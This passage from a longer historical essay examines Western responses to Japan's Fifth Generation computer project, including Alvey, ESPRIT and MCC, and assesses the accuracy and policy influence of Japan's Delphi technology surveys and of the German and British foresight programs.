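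Weizenbaum also objected to the case for an American project. Feigenbaum and McCorduck insisted that there were compelling reasons for one besides defense, but he could not find any in the forty pages that followed. He also disliked the future they recommended, in which robots would listen to lonely old people's stories so that nobody else had to. The three continued the argument in the letters pages that December, where Feigenbaum and McCorduck replied that the robot was a joke. They did not answer his complaint that they had cited an argument by the mathematician John von Neumann that, as far as Weizenbaum knew, did not exist.

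The book appeared too late to have caused any of the three programs. By the summer of 1983 Britain had approved its program, the European Community was paying for pilot projects and the American companies had founded their consortium. These dates do not fit Garvey's account, which places the consortium after the book and suggests that a Pentagon program of 1983 inspired the European one. Feigenbaum's talks began early enough to have influenced the American companies, although the audiences Garvey mentions were in universities.

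### How Britain's Alvey program got its money

British researchers were lobbying for a national program before anyone flew to Tokyo. Keliher writes that Michie and another professor, Robert Kowalski, were pressing for a special program in artificial intelligence by August 1981. The field had struggled for support in Britain since a damning official review in 1972. In September the Science and Engineering Research Council, which paid for university research, planned to cut its spending on microelectronics by 25% over five years. Laurence Clarke, an executive at the electronics company GEC who chaired one of the council's committees, and a colleague decided to resist the cut by proposing a large national program modeled on the European plans.

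The Tokyo conference gave Clarke a much better argument for funding. In November he asked the Department of Industry to organise a workshop, and in January 1982 its participants spent four days at Abingdon drawing up a five-year, £250 million program centred on artificial intelligence. All six Tokyo delegates took part. Keliher writes that the struggle for funds had become part of a British response to Japan. Later in January, industry leaders heard the proposal. They agreed that Britain needed a program but wanted to design it themselves, so Baker set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. In September it recommended spending about £350 million over five years.

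The government accepted most of this on 28 April 1983. According to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, the state would pay about £200 million, covering all of the universities' costs and half of the companies'. The minister presenting the program to the House of Lords said that Japan was undertaking a major national initiative and that Britain had to respond.

This is good evidence that the Japanese plan influenced the decision, because largely the same people had asked for support before the conference and had been losing the argument. But according to the same statement, the money "will not add to existing allocations". Government departments had to find it within their current budgets, so the plan moved public money towards computing without increasing the total.

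The Japanese plan also gave British officials a reason to ask for things they already wanted. Ringrose, who interviewed many of them, describes how civil servants at the Department of Industry designed a program that their free-market ministers could accept. Ministers disliked subsidising companies but could see a case for basic research. But if the state paid only for university research, the education department would control the money. The civil servants therefore proposed that companies pay half the cost of "pre-competitive" research, which rival firms could share because it was still far from any product. Alvey had £100 million in mind until the civil servants suggested that he triple it. The Ministry of Defence folded a chip program it was considering into Alvey's, which saved it half the cost.

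Japan was therefore partly a pretext. It was probably also a cause, since Clarke's request would likely have failed without it. The Japanese plan had less influence on what the money was for, as the two budgets show (in millions of pounds).

| | Workshop, January 1982 | Alvey report, September 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and software for designing them | 110 | 115 |
| Software engineering | 30 | 70 |
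| Artificial intelligence research | 30 | 26 |
| Demonstration projects | 30 (artificial intelligence only) | 58 |
| Interaction between people and machines | 5 | 44 |
| Other | 45 | 39 |
| Total | 250 | 352 |

Artificial intelligence research fell from 12% of the budget to 7%, although it had been central to the workshop's proposal. Most members of Alvey's committee came from industry and the civil service, and the only academic joined after the first meeting. The industrialist who prepared the section on chips, the largest item, refused to start from scratch and instead edited a draft that he and his French and German colleagues had written for the European program.

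Britain answered the Japanese plan without adopting much of its forecast. Lord Flowers, a physicist, told the House of Lords that the Alvey proposals were "a direct response to the Japanese plans" (Hansard, 1984). But he regretted that, outside the part on artificial intelligence, they neglected declarative languages such as Prolog, which were central to the Japanese design.

### ESPRIT began before the conference

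The European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology (ESPRIT) grew out of the work of a forecasting unit, which the European Commission had created in 1978. This unit, called FAST, concluded that the Community's growth depended on supporting new industries, especially information technology, and in 1980 it recommended the program. In the same year Étienne Davignon, the commissioner for industry, invited the heads of twelve companies to discuss the state of the European industry:

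- Britain: GEC, ICL and Plessey
- France: Bull, Thomson and CGE
- West Germany: Siemens, Nixdorf and AEG
- Italy: Olivetti and STET
- The Netherlands: Philips

Davignon first suggested that the companies manufacture together. They refused to give up their individual strengths, so he proposed joint pre-competitive research, which European competition law and international trade rules allowed governments to subsidise. The Commission submitted its plan in May 1982. That December the member states approved a pilot phase costing 11.5 million ECU (the Community's unit of account), or about £6.5 million. About 70% of this money went to the twelve companies that had helped design the program. The main program followed in 1984. ESPRIT covered chips, software, advanced computing, office systems and factory automation, and aimed to reduce Europe's dependence on American and Japanese imports. Ringrose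 puts its cost over ten years at 4.7 billion ECU.

Treleaven credits the Tokyo conference with prompting ESPRIT, and Sakakibara and Dodgson (2003), in *Strategic Research Partnerships*, call the program a response to the Fifth Generation. Keliher, citing a House of Lords inquiry, says it was "in no way a response". The dates support Keliher's account of how the program began. But the member states voted on the funding after the conference, so alarm about Japan may have led them to give more. Ringrose's account shows little sign of this in 1982, when the main obstacle was Margaret Thatcher's campaign for a rebate on Britain's contribution to the Community budget.

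### American companies and the new institutes

In the United States the companies acted first. In 1982 a group of them, thirteen by Garvey's account, founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). The members funded the consortium themselves to do long-term research on semiconductors and computers that they could all use. MCC built a central laboratory in Austin, Texas, where work began in 1984. Ray calls it revolutionary for the United States, where competition law had discouraged rivals from cooperating. Unlike ICOT, MCC had no fixed end date, and in the late 1980s it reorganised to give its members some results sooner.

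The American companies that funded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) presumably saw a threat from Japan, since they were spending their own money, but that threat may not have been the Fifth Generation. MCC worked on chips as well as computers, and American companies had good reason to worry about Japanese chips whether or not the Fifth Generation succeeded.

Bull, ICL and Siemens followed the Japanese example more closely when they founded the European Computer-Industry Research Centre (ECRC) in Munich in 1984. Ray describes the centre as a spontaneous answer to the Fifth Generation. It had about 50 researchers and no government funding at the start, and could change direction more easily than ICOT when its owners' needs changed. The Swedish Institute of Computer Science (SICS), founded in 1985, also worked on logic programming.

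Ray cites a 1989 count of some 20 national programs that followed the Japanese announcement. The count does not show that the announcement caused them. France and West Germany, for instance, had been running national computing programs since the 1960s.

### The older fear of Japanese chips

Japan's earlier project on very large-scale integrated circuits (VLSI), which began in 1975, had already alarmed the country's competitors. It cost 130 billion yen, more than twice as much as the Fifth Generation project, and the government paid 22%. All the major Japanese chip makers took part, and afterwards they led the world. Sakakibara and Dodgson argue that this apparent success made other countries want to copy Japanese collaboration. They cite, for example, the 1984 American law that relaxed competition rules for joint research.

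Keliher traces an influential British report on microelectronics research partly to the announcement of Japan's VLSI project. France started its own five-year plan for VLSI chips in 1977. The Pentagon began a program on high-speed chips in 1978. Some observers considered the program a reaction to Japan, but its official assessors denied this.

Without the Fifth Generation plan, Europe would very probably still have had ESPRIT. Britain might well have had a chip program too, given the Ministry of Defence's plans, and American firms would still have had a motive to pool their research. The revival of British artificial intelligence is much harder to explain without the plan. The field's supporters were asking for money before the conference, but they could not use Japan's success in memory chips to argue for reasoning machines. They could use the Fifth Generation plan, which also explains why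 British officials, scientists and companies met so urgently in January 1982.

### What the Alvey program achieved

Keliher counts 115 firms and 198 projects in the Alvey program. The Department of Trade and Industry and the research council commissioned an official evaluation, which Guy and colleagues published after the program had ended as *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991). The evaluators had begun studying the program while it was still running, a method Guy and Georghiou refer to in the title of their 1989 paper, *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research*.

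According to Ray, one of the evaluators, the evaluation found that the program mostly met its technical targets. It also broadened British research in the field, made it more coherent and created lasting networks between companies and universities. The "major disappointment" was that competitiveness declined on all the main indicators while the program ran. British firms lost market share, and foreign companies bought all or part of several major ones.

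Some of the trouble came from the collaboration itself. Partners had to agree on who would own the results before they received public money, and these negotiations delayed the start of many projects. Projects could not easily change course when the market changed, because every partner and the government had to consent. A company's withdrawal also caused problems for the remaining partners. The evaluators concluded that joint research could not revive an industry without more attention to users, better technical strategies inside firms and more patient investors. Oakley, Alvey's director, broadly agreed. In *Look Back in Alvey*, he argues that support for research alone is not enough to build a high-technology industry, though he credits the program with better collaboration and a pool of skilled people.

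British firms might have done even worse without the program, so the decline does not prove that it had no effect. They started with about 4% of the world market in 1981, against 19% for Japan and 47% for the United States. The program was also small. IBM alone spent over £3 billion a year on research and development, by Keliher's figure, so the whole five-year Alvey budget equaled about six weeks of IBM's spending. A program of that size was unlikely to reverse the decline.

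### What the West copied

Treleaven thinks the Fifth Generation's greatest effect abroad was on how Europeans organised research. Before the conference, he writes, companies and universities had little contact even within one country. Afterwards, joint pre-competitive programs became governments' standard way to fund research. His own university, in London, came to work more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company.

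Ray agrees that the networks were valuable but argues that the West had misread the Japanese model. In most of MITI's earlier projects, rival firms divided up the tasks and kept their commercially valuable knowledge to themselves. They also knew what they had to build, because they were catching up with IBM and other American firms. The Alvey program expected competitors to share knowledge about technologies still far from the market. In Ray's view, it "asked more from collaborative research than had been achieved in Japan".

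The Fifth Generation project made the confusion worse because it was basic research, and nobody yet knew whether MITI's methods would work for that. Western governments had seen the chip project succeed and assumed the new one would too.

Ray's explanation fits the evaluation better than Treleaven's enthusiasm does, but they are mostly discussing different results. In Britain, research became better organised while the industry it was meant to help declined. Treleaven is less convincing when he credits Japan. Davignon settled on joint pre-competitive research in 1980 because the companies would accept no closer cooperation and the law allowed it. British officials chose it because their ministers would pay for it. Even the Japanese model was partly European, since MITI had based the legal form of its research associations on those that Britain began setting up in 1917.

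## Japan's Delphi surveys since 1971

Japan's national technology survey had no budget for building what it forecast, so it is a better test than the Fifth Generation project of whether forecasts themselves steer technology. In each edition, the organisers ask large numbers of scientists and engineers when several hundred developments will happen, in fields from cancer treatment to road traffic. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government institute, has run the surveys since the fifth edition in 1992. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, writes that no other country has kept up such a series without a break. Panels of experts later judged that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true, fully or in part. Much of that 70% consists of topics that came true only in part, and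 there is little firm evidence that the surveys changed what Japan funded or built.

### How a topic gets its date

The organisers begin by writing topics, which are short statements of something that may happen. Each topic specifies a stage: scientists explain a phenomenon, engineers develop a technology, the technology comes into practical use, or it spreads widely. The forecast date depends a good deal on the stage. In the 2010 survey, experts expected cheap thin-film solar cells with an efficiency of 20% to exist by 2019 but to enter general use only in 2027.

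For the 2019 survey, 74 specialists in seven panels chose 702 topics. NISTEP gave them the previous survey's topics, a map of active research areas, and material its staff collected from research grants, press releases and the minutes of government councils. One of the topics was the gate-type quantum computer, which runs a program step by step on quantum bits.

In February and March 2019, 6,697 people answered an online questionnaire. For each topic, NISTEP asked how important it was for Japan, how competitive the country was, and when the technology would first work anywhere in the world. For the date, respondents chose a five-year period, such as 2031 to 2035. The median answer is the group's forecast, and the first and third quartiles show the spread. In May and June, the same people saw the first results and answered the same questions again.

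*量子科学技術の将来展望* (Gamo [蒲生], 2019) gives 2035 as the forecast for the quantum computer, with the middle half of the answers falling between 2030 and 2042. Quoting only 2035 omits this twelve-year spread. Spreads of eight to twelve years were typical.

The second round usually changes the dates only slightly. In *第10回科学技術予測調査 分野別科学技術予測の詳細分析*, Yokoo and Koshiba (横尾 and 小柴, 2016) found that the second round of the 2015 survey made the forecast date two or three years later for about 20% of the topics. It also narrowed the spread of answers, which is its purpose, but closer agreement among experts doesn't necessarily make their forecasts more accurate. Some of the narrowing may also come from people dropping out between rounds rather than changing their minds. In 2019, 5,352 people took part in the second round, a fifth fewer than in the first.

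The number of topics nearly doubled over the first five surveys, while the number of responses fell sharply after the first survey and did not recover until 1992.

| Survey | Looks ahead to | Topics | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1971 | 2000 | 644 | 2,482 |
| Second, 1977 | 2005 | 656 | 1,316 |
| Third, 1982 | 2010 | 800 | 1,727 |
| Fourth, 1987 | 2015 | 1,071 | 2,007 |
| Fifth, 1992 | 2020 | 1,149 | 2,385 |
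| Eleventh, 2019 | 2050 | 702 | 5,352 |
| Twelfth, 2025 | 2055 | 836 | over 4,700 |

Cuhls writes that most other countries lost interest in forecasting in the 1970s because their forecasters had not foreseen the oil crisis. The Japanese organisers continued their surveys, concluding that an unpredictable future was a reason to update their information regularly. By the early 1990s foreign governments were interested again, and Germany repeated the fifth survey a year after Japan ran it.

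According to NISTEP, the organisers also switched around 2000 from asking what kind of society technical progress would produce to asking what technology a desirable society would need.

### Most of the successes were partial

The usual realisation rate of 70% includes topics that were only partly realised. *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*, by the Institute for Future Engineering, which has long worked on the surveys, lists fully and partly realised topics separately. It shows how panels judged each survey roughly twenty years later.

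| Survey | Year of judgment | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second, 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third, 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth, 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth, 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

If we weight each survey by its number of topics, about 18% of topics had fully come true after some twenty years and another 53% had partly come true. Yokoo reports that the fully realised share kept growing as the surveys aged. The unrealised share stayed at about 30%, which suggests that those topics were either very difficult or no longer of interest.

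The rating "partly realised" can cover anything from slight to substantial progress. In a later study by the Institute for Future Engineering, *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2022), a topic qualifies if some of the several things it mentions have happened, if it has happened to some extent but its definition is unclear, or if it has happened in some places or cases but not all. These criteria are so loose that a panel could find partial success in almost any active field of research.

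Some of the panels' judgments in 2009 support this. The 1992 survey had forecast that artificial intelligence imitating the brain's thought process would arrive in 2017, but the panel decided that it already partly existed. The panel reached the same verdict on a forecast that human effort would help to balance the Earth's heat budget. Yokoo lists both among thirteen topics that came true more than five years early. All thirteen were only partly realised, so the list is weak evidence that the experts had been too cautious.

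Different panels also seem to have applied different standards. In 1994 the judges found that 84% of the second survey's topics had at least partly come true. Cuhls gives 68% for the same survey. This figure appears to date from 2004 or later, because the same set of figures covers the fourth survey, which was first scored in 2004. Technologies seldom disappear once they exist, so the later judges were probably stricter.

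The fall in full successes from 28% to 10% may reflect changes in the survey topics rather than worse forecasting. The Institute for Future Engineering found that topics with near-term dates made up 24% of the first survey and 2% of the fifth. Later surveys also had more topics about the widespread use of a technology. Widespread use depends on social conditions and has no clear threshold, so judges often chose "partly".

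A more serious weakness is that the panels did not compare the forecast years with the actual ones. Yokoo reasonably explains that it was often difficult to say exactly when a development had happened, but the realisation rate therefore leaves out the dates that respondents had spent two rounds estimating. A service forecast for 1980 that appeared in 1998 counts as a success. The dates did contain some information, because topics that the experts expected early came true more often than those they expected late. This shows that the experts could roughly separate easy problems from hard ones, but not whether their dates were accurate.

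The surveys' accuracy scores also lack a benchmark. Scientists choose the topics from work that already looks promising, and much of it would presumably succeed to some extent within twenty years. A score of 70% would mean more if we knew how well an informed outsider would have done with the same list.

The Institute for Future Engineering's 2022 study used a more careful procedure. Its staff looked for press releases and news reports to support each judgment, sent doubtful cases to NISTEP's network of experts, and then asked people who had worked on earlier surveys to decide. The study covered 1,596 topics, mainly from the sixth and seventh surveys, plus topics from the fifth that earlier judges had marked as unrealised. About 70% were again judged to have been realised, counting full and partial realisation together.

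### Where the experts were right and wrong

The best forecasts concerned services that people now get through the Internet. In the 1971 survey, experts expected a worldwide system for booking transport and large hotels in 1980 and direct access to foreign databanks in 1987. In 1992, they forecast that by 2005 people would commonly search an electronic library of books, pictures and films. Yokoo points out that the surveys included many uses of the Internet without mentioning it by name.

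The surveys were less successful at predicting which technology would carry these services. The 1992 survey forecast that by 2004 Japan would have automatic connections to almost every country through ISDN, a standard for sending voice and data over digital telephone lines. This never happened because a different technology took over. The surveys would have served a company well as a guide to what customers would want, but it could have lost a lot of money by using them to choose network equipment. Such failures were common. In the fourth and fifth surveys, the panels blamed a rival technology for about 30% of the unrealised topics.

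A survey can miss a breakthrough that is about to happen, as the sixth survey did with animal cloning. NISTEP carried it out just before February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's body cell. Respondents expected livestock to be cloned from such cells in 2015. The 1971 survey had come much closer, forecasting that laboratory animals would be copied from body cells in 2000.

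Yokoo attributes the error partly to the median, which can hide a well-informed minority. Suppose nine experts give the years 2003, 2005, 2010, 2012, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2025 and 2030. The median is 2015, and it stays there if the first expert has heard about a successful experiment and answers 1997 instead of 2003. In the second round, this expert will see that almost everyone else disagrees, and may move towards the group. The spread of answers would give some warning of disagreement, but even the lower quartile may not move if only one expert is well informed.

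Preventing metastasis, the spread of cancer to other parts of the body, is the clearest example of a goal whose forecast date kept moving later.

| Survey | Forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 |
| 2010 | 2023 for the technique, 2032 for general clinical use | 13 and 22 |

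Three of the surveys have two dates because the organisers put the same topic in both the medical and the life science sections, and the two groups of respondents gave dates three or four years apart. The experts kept predicting a solution in about fifteen to twenty years, although they had more than three decades of evidence that this was too optimistic. Yokoo describes a similar pattern for systems to control city traffic, which experts in 1971 expected by 1983 and experts in 1992 expected by 2003. In such cases, the experts seem to have expressed little more than a belief that the problem was hard but worth working on.

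### Did the misses come from deliberate choices?

Cuhls objects that this kind of scoring counts a technology the government chose to drop as a miss. This would matter in practice if the government had dropped many of the missed technologies. The panels' notes on why topics failed allow a rough check.

Technical difficulty was by far the most common reason that topics went unrealised. In medicine and health care, it accounted for more than 75% of the unrealised topics. Cost was important in energy, transport and space, as were rival technologies in communications. Social problems and lack of demand explained a larger share of the failures in the first two surveys than in later ones.

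A few cases look like choices. The 1992 survey expected that by 2006 Japan would have rules for releasing useful genetically modified organisms outdoors and would be using them to clean up pollution. The panel attributed the forecast's failure to social problems, and the public may well have preferred not to take the risk. The same category includes the permanent disposal of highly radioactive waste, but that looks more like an unsolved problem than a choice, because Japan still had the waste and needed somewhere to put it.

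The check has limits because the panels had no category for a technology that the government had deliberately dropped. If officials stop funding research, the technical problem remains unsolved, and a panel may record it as too difficult. Some of Cuhls's cases could be hidden this way, but such decisions are unlikely to explain the most prominent failures. Nobody decided against developing an HIV vaccine, which the 1992 survey forecast for 2003, or against stopping the spread of cancer.

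The way the organisers write topics also makes deliberate avoidance rare. Most of the topics that Yokoo lists describe cures, safer cities, better machines or scientific discoveries, which readers have little reason to prevent. Cuhls's problem would be much more serious for a survey made up largely of warnings.

Her objection also applies to the successes, since some forecasts may have come true only because a ministry acted on them. The realisation rate can therefore be too high as well as too low, and we can't tell which without knowing how the government responded. A list of technologies that officials abandoned after reading a survey would best support her view, but she does not name any in her article.

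### The search for steering

Cuhls's most specific example of influence is the fax machine. She writes that in 1972, the year after the first survey appeared, government ministries used its results to give companies a "clear signal" to bet on fax. Japanese companies later became very successful in this market, so this could be an important case of steering. But she gives it only one sentence, which does not identify the ministries or companies or explain what the signal was.

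Companies also had a good reason to develop fax whether or not a ministry encouraged them. Japanese writing uses thousands of characters, which made it awkward to send by telex, the usual way to transmit text at the time. Fax avoided the problem by sending a picture of the page. To show that the survey made a difference, a historian would need to find a company that started or expanded its work on fax after 1972 and gave the official signal as a reason. Without such evidence, the example shows at most that officials took up a forecast.

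There is also little evidence of how the surveys affected companies in general. From the fourth survey onwards, the organisers published an easy-to-read version for firms and the public, and later versions included manga. Cuhls says the results used to be better known, but doesn't say how many firms used them or what those firms did differently.

The survey's role in government is better documented. In 2001 Japan set up the Council for Science and Technology Policy, chaired by the prime minister, to draw up the five-year Basic Plans that structure state spending on research. NISTEP ran the eighth survey earlier than usual so the results would be ready for the third plan, which began in 2006. The Institute for Future Engineering, which did part of the work, said the survey was meant to contribute directly to setting priorities, a clear change from the early surveys.

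It is harder to find a decision that the eighth survey changed. According to Cuhls, the first Basic Plan had already doubled government spending on research and development. The second had made life sciences, information technology, the environment and nanotechnology its priorities. Both happened before NISTEP reorganised its work to serve the planners. We could credit the survey with influencing the third plan only if we could show that the council added, dropped or resized something because of it. The council wanted the information, which is good evidence that it was interested in the survey's results, but not that they affected spending.

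The survey also provided material for Innovation 25, a government strategy that looked ahead to 2025. The strategy presented Delphi results as stories about future innovations. Cuhls reports that the stories were well known, though people found them simplistic, linear and too optimistic. Over time, readers forgot that the stories had come from the survey.

This may help to explain why, according to an evaluation in 2014 and 2015, the foresight program was no longer well known among policymakers and some did not know about it at all. By then NISTEP had spent about a decade directing its work more towards the government. Some officials also doubted that the state still needed its own survey when anyone could find technical information on the Internet.

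Policymakers can be influenced by a survey they have never heard of if their staff read it and pass on the results. This kind of influence leaves hardly any trace, so an outsider cannot distinguish it from no influence. The finding is stronger evidence against the idea that the surveys gave Japan a common view of its priorities, since people would have to recognise that view as shared.

Cuhls argues more modestly that the surveys kept earthquake prediction and prevention on the political agenda even when there were few earthquakes. This seems plausible, because a questionnaire that covers the subject every five years does so whether or not there has been a recent disaster. But Japan would never have forgotten about earthquakes altogether, and Cuhls does not compare the attention they received with that given to a similar danger outside the surveys.

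There is also reason to suspect that experts often recorded what was already happening. The panels for the 2019 survey started partly from existing grants and official discussions. About 67% of the respondents came from academic institutions, according to the Institute for Future Engineering. Cuhls accepts that experts want their own topics on the agenda, partly for the sake of their budgets, but she thinks they also took part out of public duty. If a field appears in the survey because it already has grants, the survey may have contributed very little to any grants it receives later.

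Sometimes an outside event clearly changed the experts' priorities. In 2019 they gave an ultra-light sensor for detecting infections an importance score of 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 2. When NISTEP repeated the questions in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the score rose to 1.44, as Koiwai (小岩井, 2026) reports in *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測*. Any increase in spending on such sensors after 2021 would follow the survey, but the pandemic would be a far better explanation for both the spending and the higher score.

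### The 2025 edition and its AI topics

NISTEP ran the twelfth survey between 2022 and 2024. It published the Delphi results in May 2025 (Kurogi [黒木], 2025, *第12回科学技術予測調査*) and the final report on 6 March 2026. The survey combined the Delphi with a search for early signs of change, an exercise in which young people and other citizens described the future they wanted, and a set of scenarios.

NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024) describes the questionnaire. Respondents first rated their expertise on a topic, then its importance and Japan's international position in it. They gave one date for when the technology would work somewhere in the world and another for when it would be in use in Japan. They could also answer that it already existed or would never happen. Finally, they chose up to three measures Japan should prioritize, such as training people, funding research or changing the law. These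 last answers are probably more useful to an official than the dates, because they suggest what to do.

The edition was meant to inform the seventh Basic Plan, for 2026 to 2030. The final report came out only in the year the plan was due to start, but the Delphi results were available earlier, and a Cabinet Office paper on the plan mentions the survey as one way to identify important technologies. The chair of the survey's main committee was also a member of the council responsible for the plans. In June 2026 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reused slides from the final report in a reference document. Officials evidently know about this edition, but none of this shows that it changed their decisions.

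The experts gave their highest importance scores to recycling materials in battery production (1.95 out of 2) and to managing floods in cities (1.89). AI appeared in many more topics than before. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (岸本 and 富澤, 2025, *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*) searched all the surveys for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and found 122 topics.

| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
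|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

The number of topics that mention AI rises and falls with general enthusiasm for the field, so on this subject the organisers followed other people's expectations. Kishimoto and Tomizawa connect the first peak with the boom of the 1980s, when MITI was also paying for its Fifth Generation computers, and the second with the boom that began around 2010. Panels choose the topics a few years before publication, so the survey lags somewhat behind the mood. The 2010 survey was supposed to look thirty years ahead, yet none of its topics mentioned AI, though a search for two terms will miss related work under other names.

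Many of the 44 topics in the 2025 edition are practical, and respondents rated some of these as more important for Japan than general-purpose AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI that drafts and compares designs for infrastructure scored 86 for importance, and technology to stop the spread of false information scored 85. General-purpose AI that outperforms specialists scored 79. Measures to prepare for a "singularity", in which AI surpasses humans, scored 78, and AI that can form hypotheses and test them by experiment scored 72.

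The wording of a topic may have affected these scores. In 2019 the experts gave only 62 to a society in which AI is widespread and 30% of people of working age do not work. The 2025 edition instead described AI and robots that create new kinds of jobs, make working arrangements more varied and halve average working hours, and this topic scored 86. Both topics describe machines taking over a lot of human work, but the second makes it sound much more attractive.

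Okamura, Ogura and Kurogi (岡村, 小倉 and 黒木, 2025) report in *第12回科学技術予測調査シナリオ調査* that the experts expected this second future to arrive in Japan in 2038. The experts gave 2037 for a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) and an interface that would let people record, edit and share their experiences, including their state of mind. They answered the survey in the summer of 2024, so their views on AI were more than a year and a half old when the final report appeared.

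The forecast for 2038 will also be difficult to score because it combines new jobs, more varied work and a halving of working hours, and only the last would be a radical change. If AI creates some new occupations but people work almost as long as they do today, a future panel following the present rules could record the forecast as partly realised.

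## The German and British foresight programs of the 1990s

In the early 1990s, Germany and Britain borrowed the Delphi survey from Japan. The German research ministry wanted to test whether the method worked outside Japan and to give scientists and companies something to discuss. The British government wanted a list of priorities to guide its research spending. Germany's forecasts were very similar to Japan's, but it is hard to find a decision they changed. British officials could soon report that more than half of research council spending matched the new priorities, although much of that research would have gone ahead anyway.

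### Putting Japan's questions to German experts

The German government did little foresight until reunification strained its budget and made it choose more carefully what to fund. The research ministry commissioned the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research to repeat Japan's fifth survey, and published the German results in August 1993. *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology* (Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues, 1994) then compared the two countries' answers.

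The German team translated the questions as literally as it could, because a change of wording might have created a false difference between the countries. But it replaced Tokyo Bay with the Rhine and dropped three topics, including one on cosmetics for Japanese skin. One of the remaining topics described a "capsule" that would make people younger while they slept. The translators had to guess whether this meant a pill or a bed, and chose the bed. Some respondents ticked "never" for a topic on a "totally" loss-free use of energy because they took it for a perpetual motion machine.

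| | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Experts approached | 3,334 | 3,534 |
| Answered the first round | 2,781 (83%) | 1,056 (30%) |
| Answered the second round | 2,385 | 857 |

The Japanese organisers had a list of experts from earlier surveys, while the Germans had to start from public directories. Some Germans also disliked the idea of the survey. One respondent hoped that it would have no effect on policy, because "You cannot predict science."

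### Similar dates, different priorities

The average forecast date for the 1,146 shared topics was 2006 in both countries, but this is weak evidence of agreement. Respondents chose one of six five-year periods from 1991 to 2020, or answered that the development would not happen by then, which the analysts counted as 2021 to 2025. Random choices among these seven options would have produced a median of about 2008.

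The answers to individual topics are better evidence of agreement. The German and Japanese dates were less than three years apart for 62% of the topics. Based roughly on the spread of each country's dates, the share expected by chance alone is under a third.

In the first round, the Germans were more optimistic than the Japanese, generally giving dates a few years earlier and less weight to technical obstacles. Most of this gap closed in the second round, although neither group had seen the other's answers. Kuwahara and colleagues conclude that Delphi results depend little on national peculiarities and that technical information crosses borders quickly. That may be true, but it does not explain why the gap closed. Feedback draws people towards the median of their own group, so it should narrow the range of German answers without moving the German median towards Japan's. Perhaps reconsidering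 their answers made the Germans more cautious, or the 199 people who dropped out had been the most optimistic.

Experts in two countries can agree on a date and both be wrong. Japanese panels later judged that about a third of the fifth survey's topics had not even partly come true by 2009. Since the German dates were similar, the German experts presumably made many of the same mistakes.

The two groups disagreed more about what was important. The average topic scored 65 out of 100 for importance in Japan and 59 in Germany. Both groups put the environment, life sciences and medicine at the top, but the Japanese rated technology for controlling the movements of fish shoals at 60 and the Germans rated it at 9. The Germans rated materials more highly and expected progress there sooner, while the Japanese did the same for information technology and electronics. Kuwahara and colleagues attribute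 this to the strength of the German chemical industry and the Japanese electronics industry. If they are right, the experts' priorities partly reflected what each country was already doing.

Some apparent differences came from the translation. Japanese experts named lack of funding as an obstacle for 29% of topics on average, and German experts for 11%. But the German questionnaire used a word meaning "shortage of capital", and several respondents commented that Germany had plenty of capital and people were not investing it in this kind of research.

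### What Germany did with the results

Paul Krüger, the German research minister, wrote in his foreword to the comparison that the survey results were "not the truth". He encouraged officials and managers to discuss them and put them into practice "in this or that way", and promised to continue a "strategic dialogue" with industry and science. He announced no funding and named no project that his ministry had started or stopped because of the survey. Krüger had good reason to be cautious, because critics had objected that a Delphi survey might suit Japan but not a country whose scientists had so much freedom to choose their research.

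There is even less evidence about German companies. In Japan, NISTEP had at least questioned buyers of its fourth survey report. Of the 247 who replied in 1990, 73% found the information at least somewhat useful. Their favourite part was the forecast dates, which 76% had used. But these people had chosen to buy the report, and their answers don't show what they did differently after reading it.

Germany ran a second survey in 1998. According to Cuhls, it shared only about 30% of its topics with Japan's sixth survey, and each country published its own report. The Germans could therefore ask more questions suited to Germany, but the change is again evidence of interest in the method rather than of an effect on research. *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making* (Havas, Schartinger and Weber, 2010) notes that even the evaluation of a later German foresight program, Futur, was not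 publicly available.

### Fifteen British panels and 360 recommendations

In 1992, the British government created the Office of Science and Technology to get better value from public research. But other ministries kept about three-quarters of the research budget, and the research councils, which fund university science, decided how to spend most of the rest. The office needed a way to influence this spending, and in 1993 it announced the Technology Foresight Programme. Unlike the Alvey program of the 1980s, the new program covered every field from farming to finance and began without its own research fund.

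*Role and Effects of Foresight in the United Kingdom*, which Luke Georghiou and Michael Keenan wrote for a workshop of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), gives the fullest account of what happened. Georghiou and Keenan had some stake in the program, because their institute at the University of Manchester, PREST, had helped to design it.

The organisers asked experts to name other experts, which produced 6,000 names, many of them new to officials. Nominations from ministries and research councils brought the total to about 10,000. Close to 300 people, mostly from industry, served unpaid on 15 panels for sectors such as chemicals, transport and financial services. The organisers had told them to expect about one day of work a month, but some worked every weekend because ministers wanted the results by the spring of 1995.

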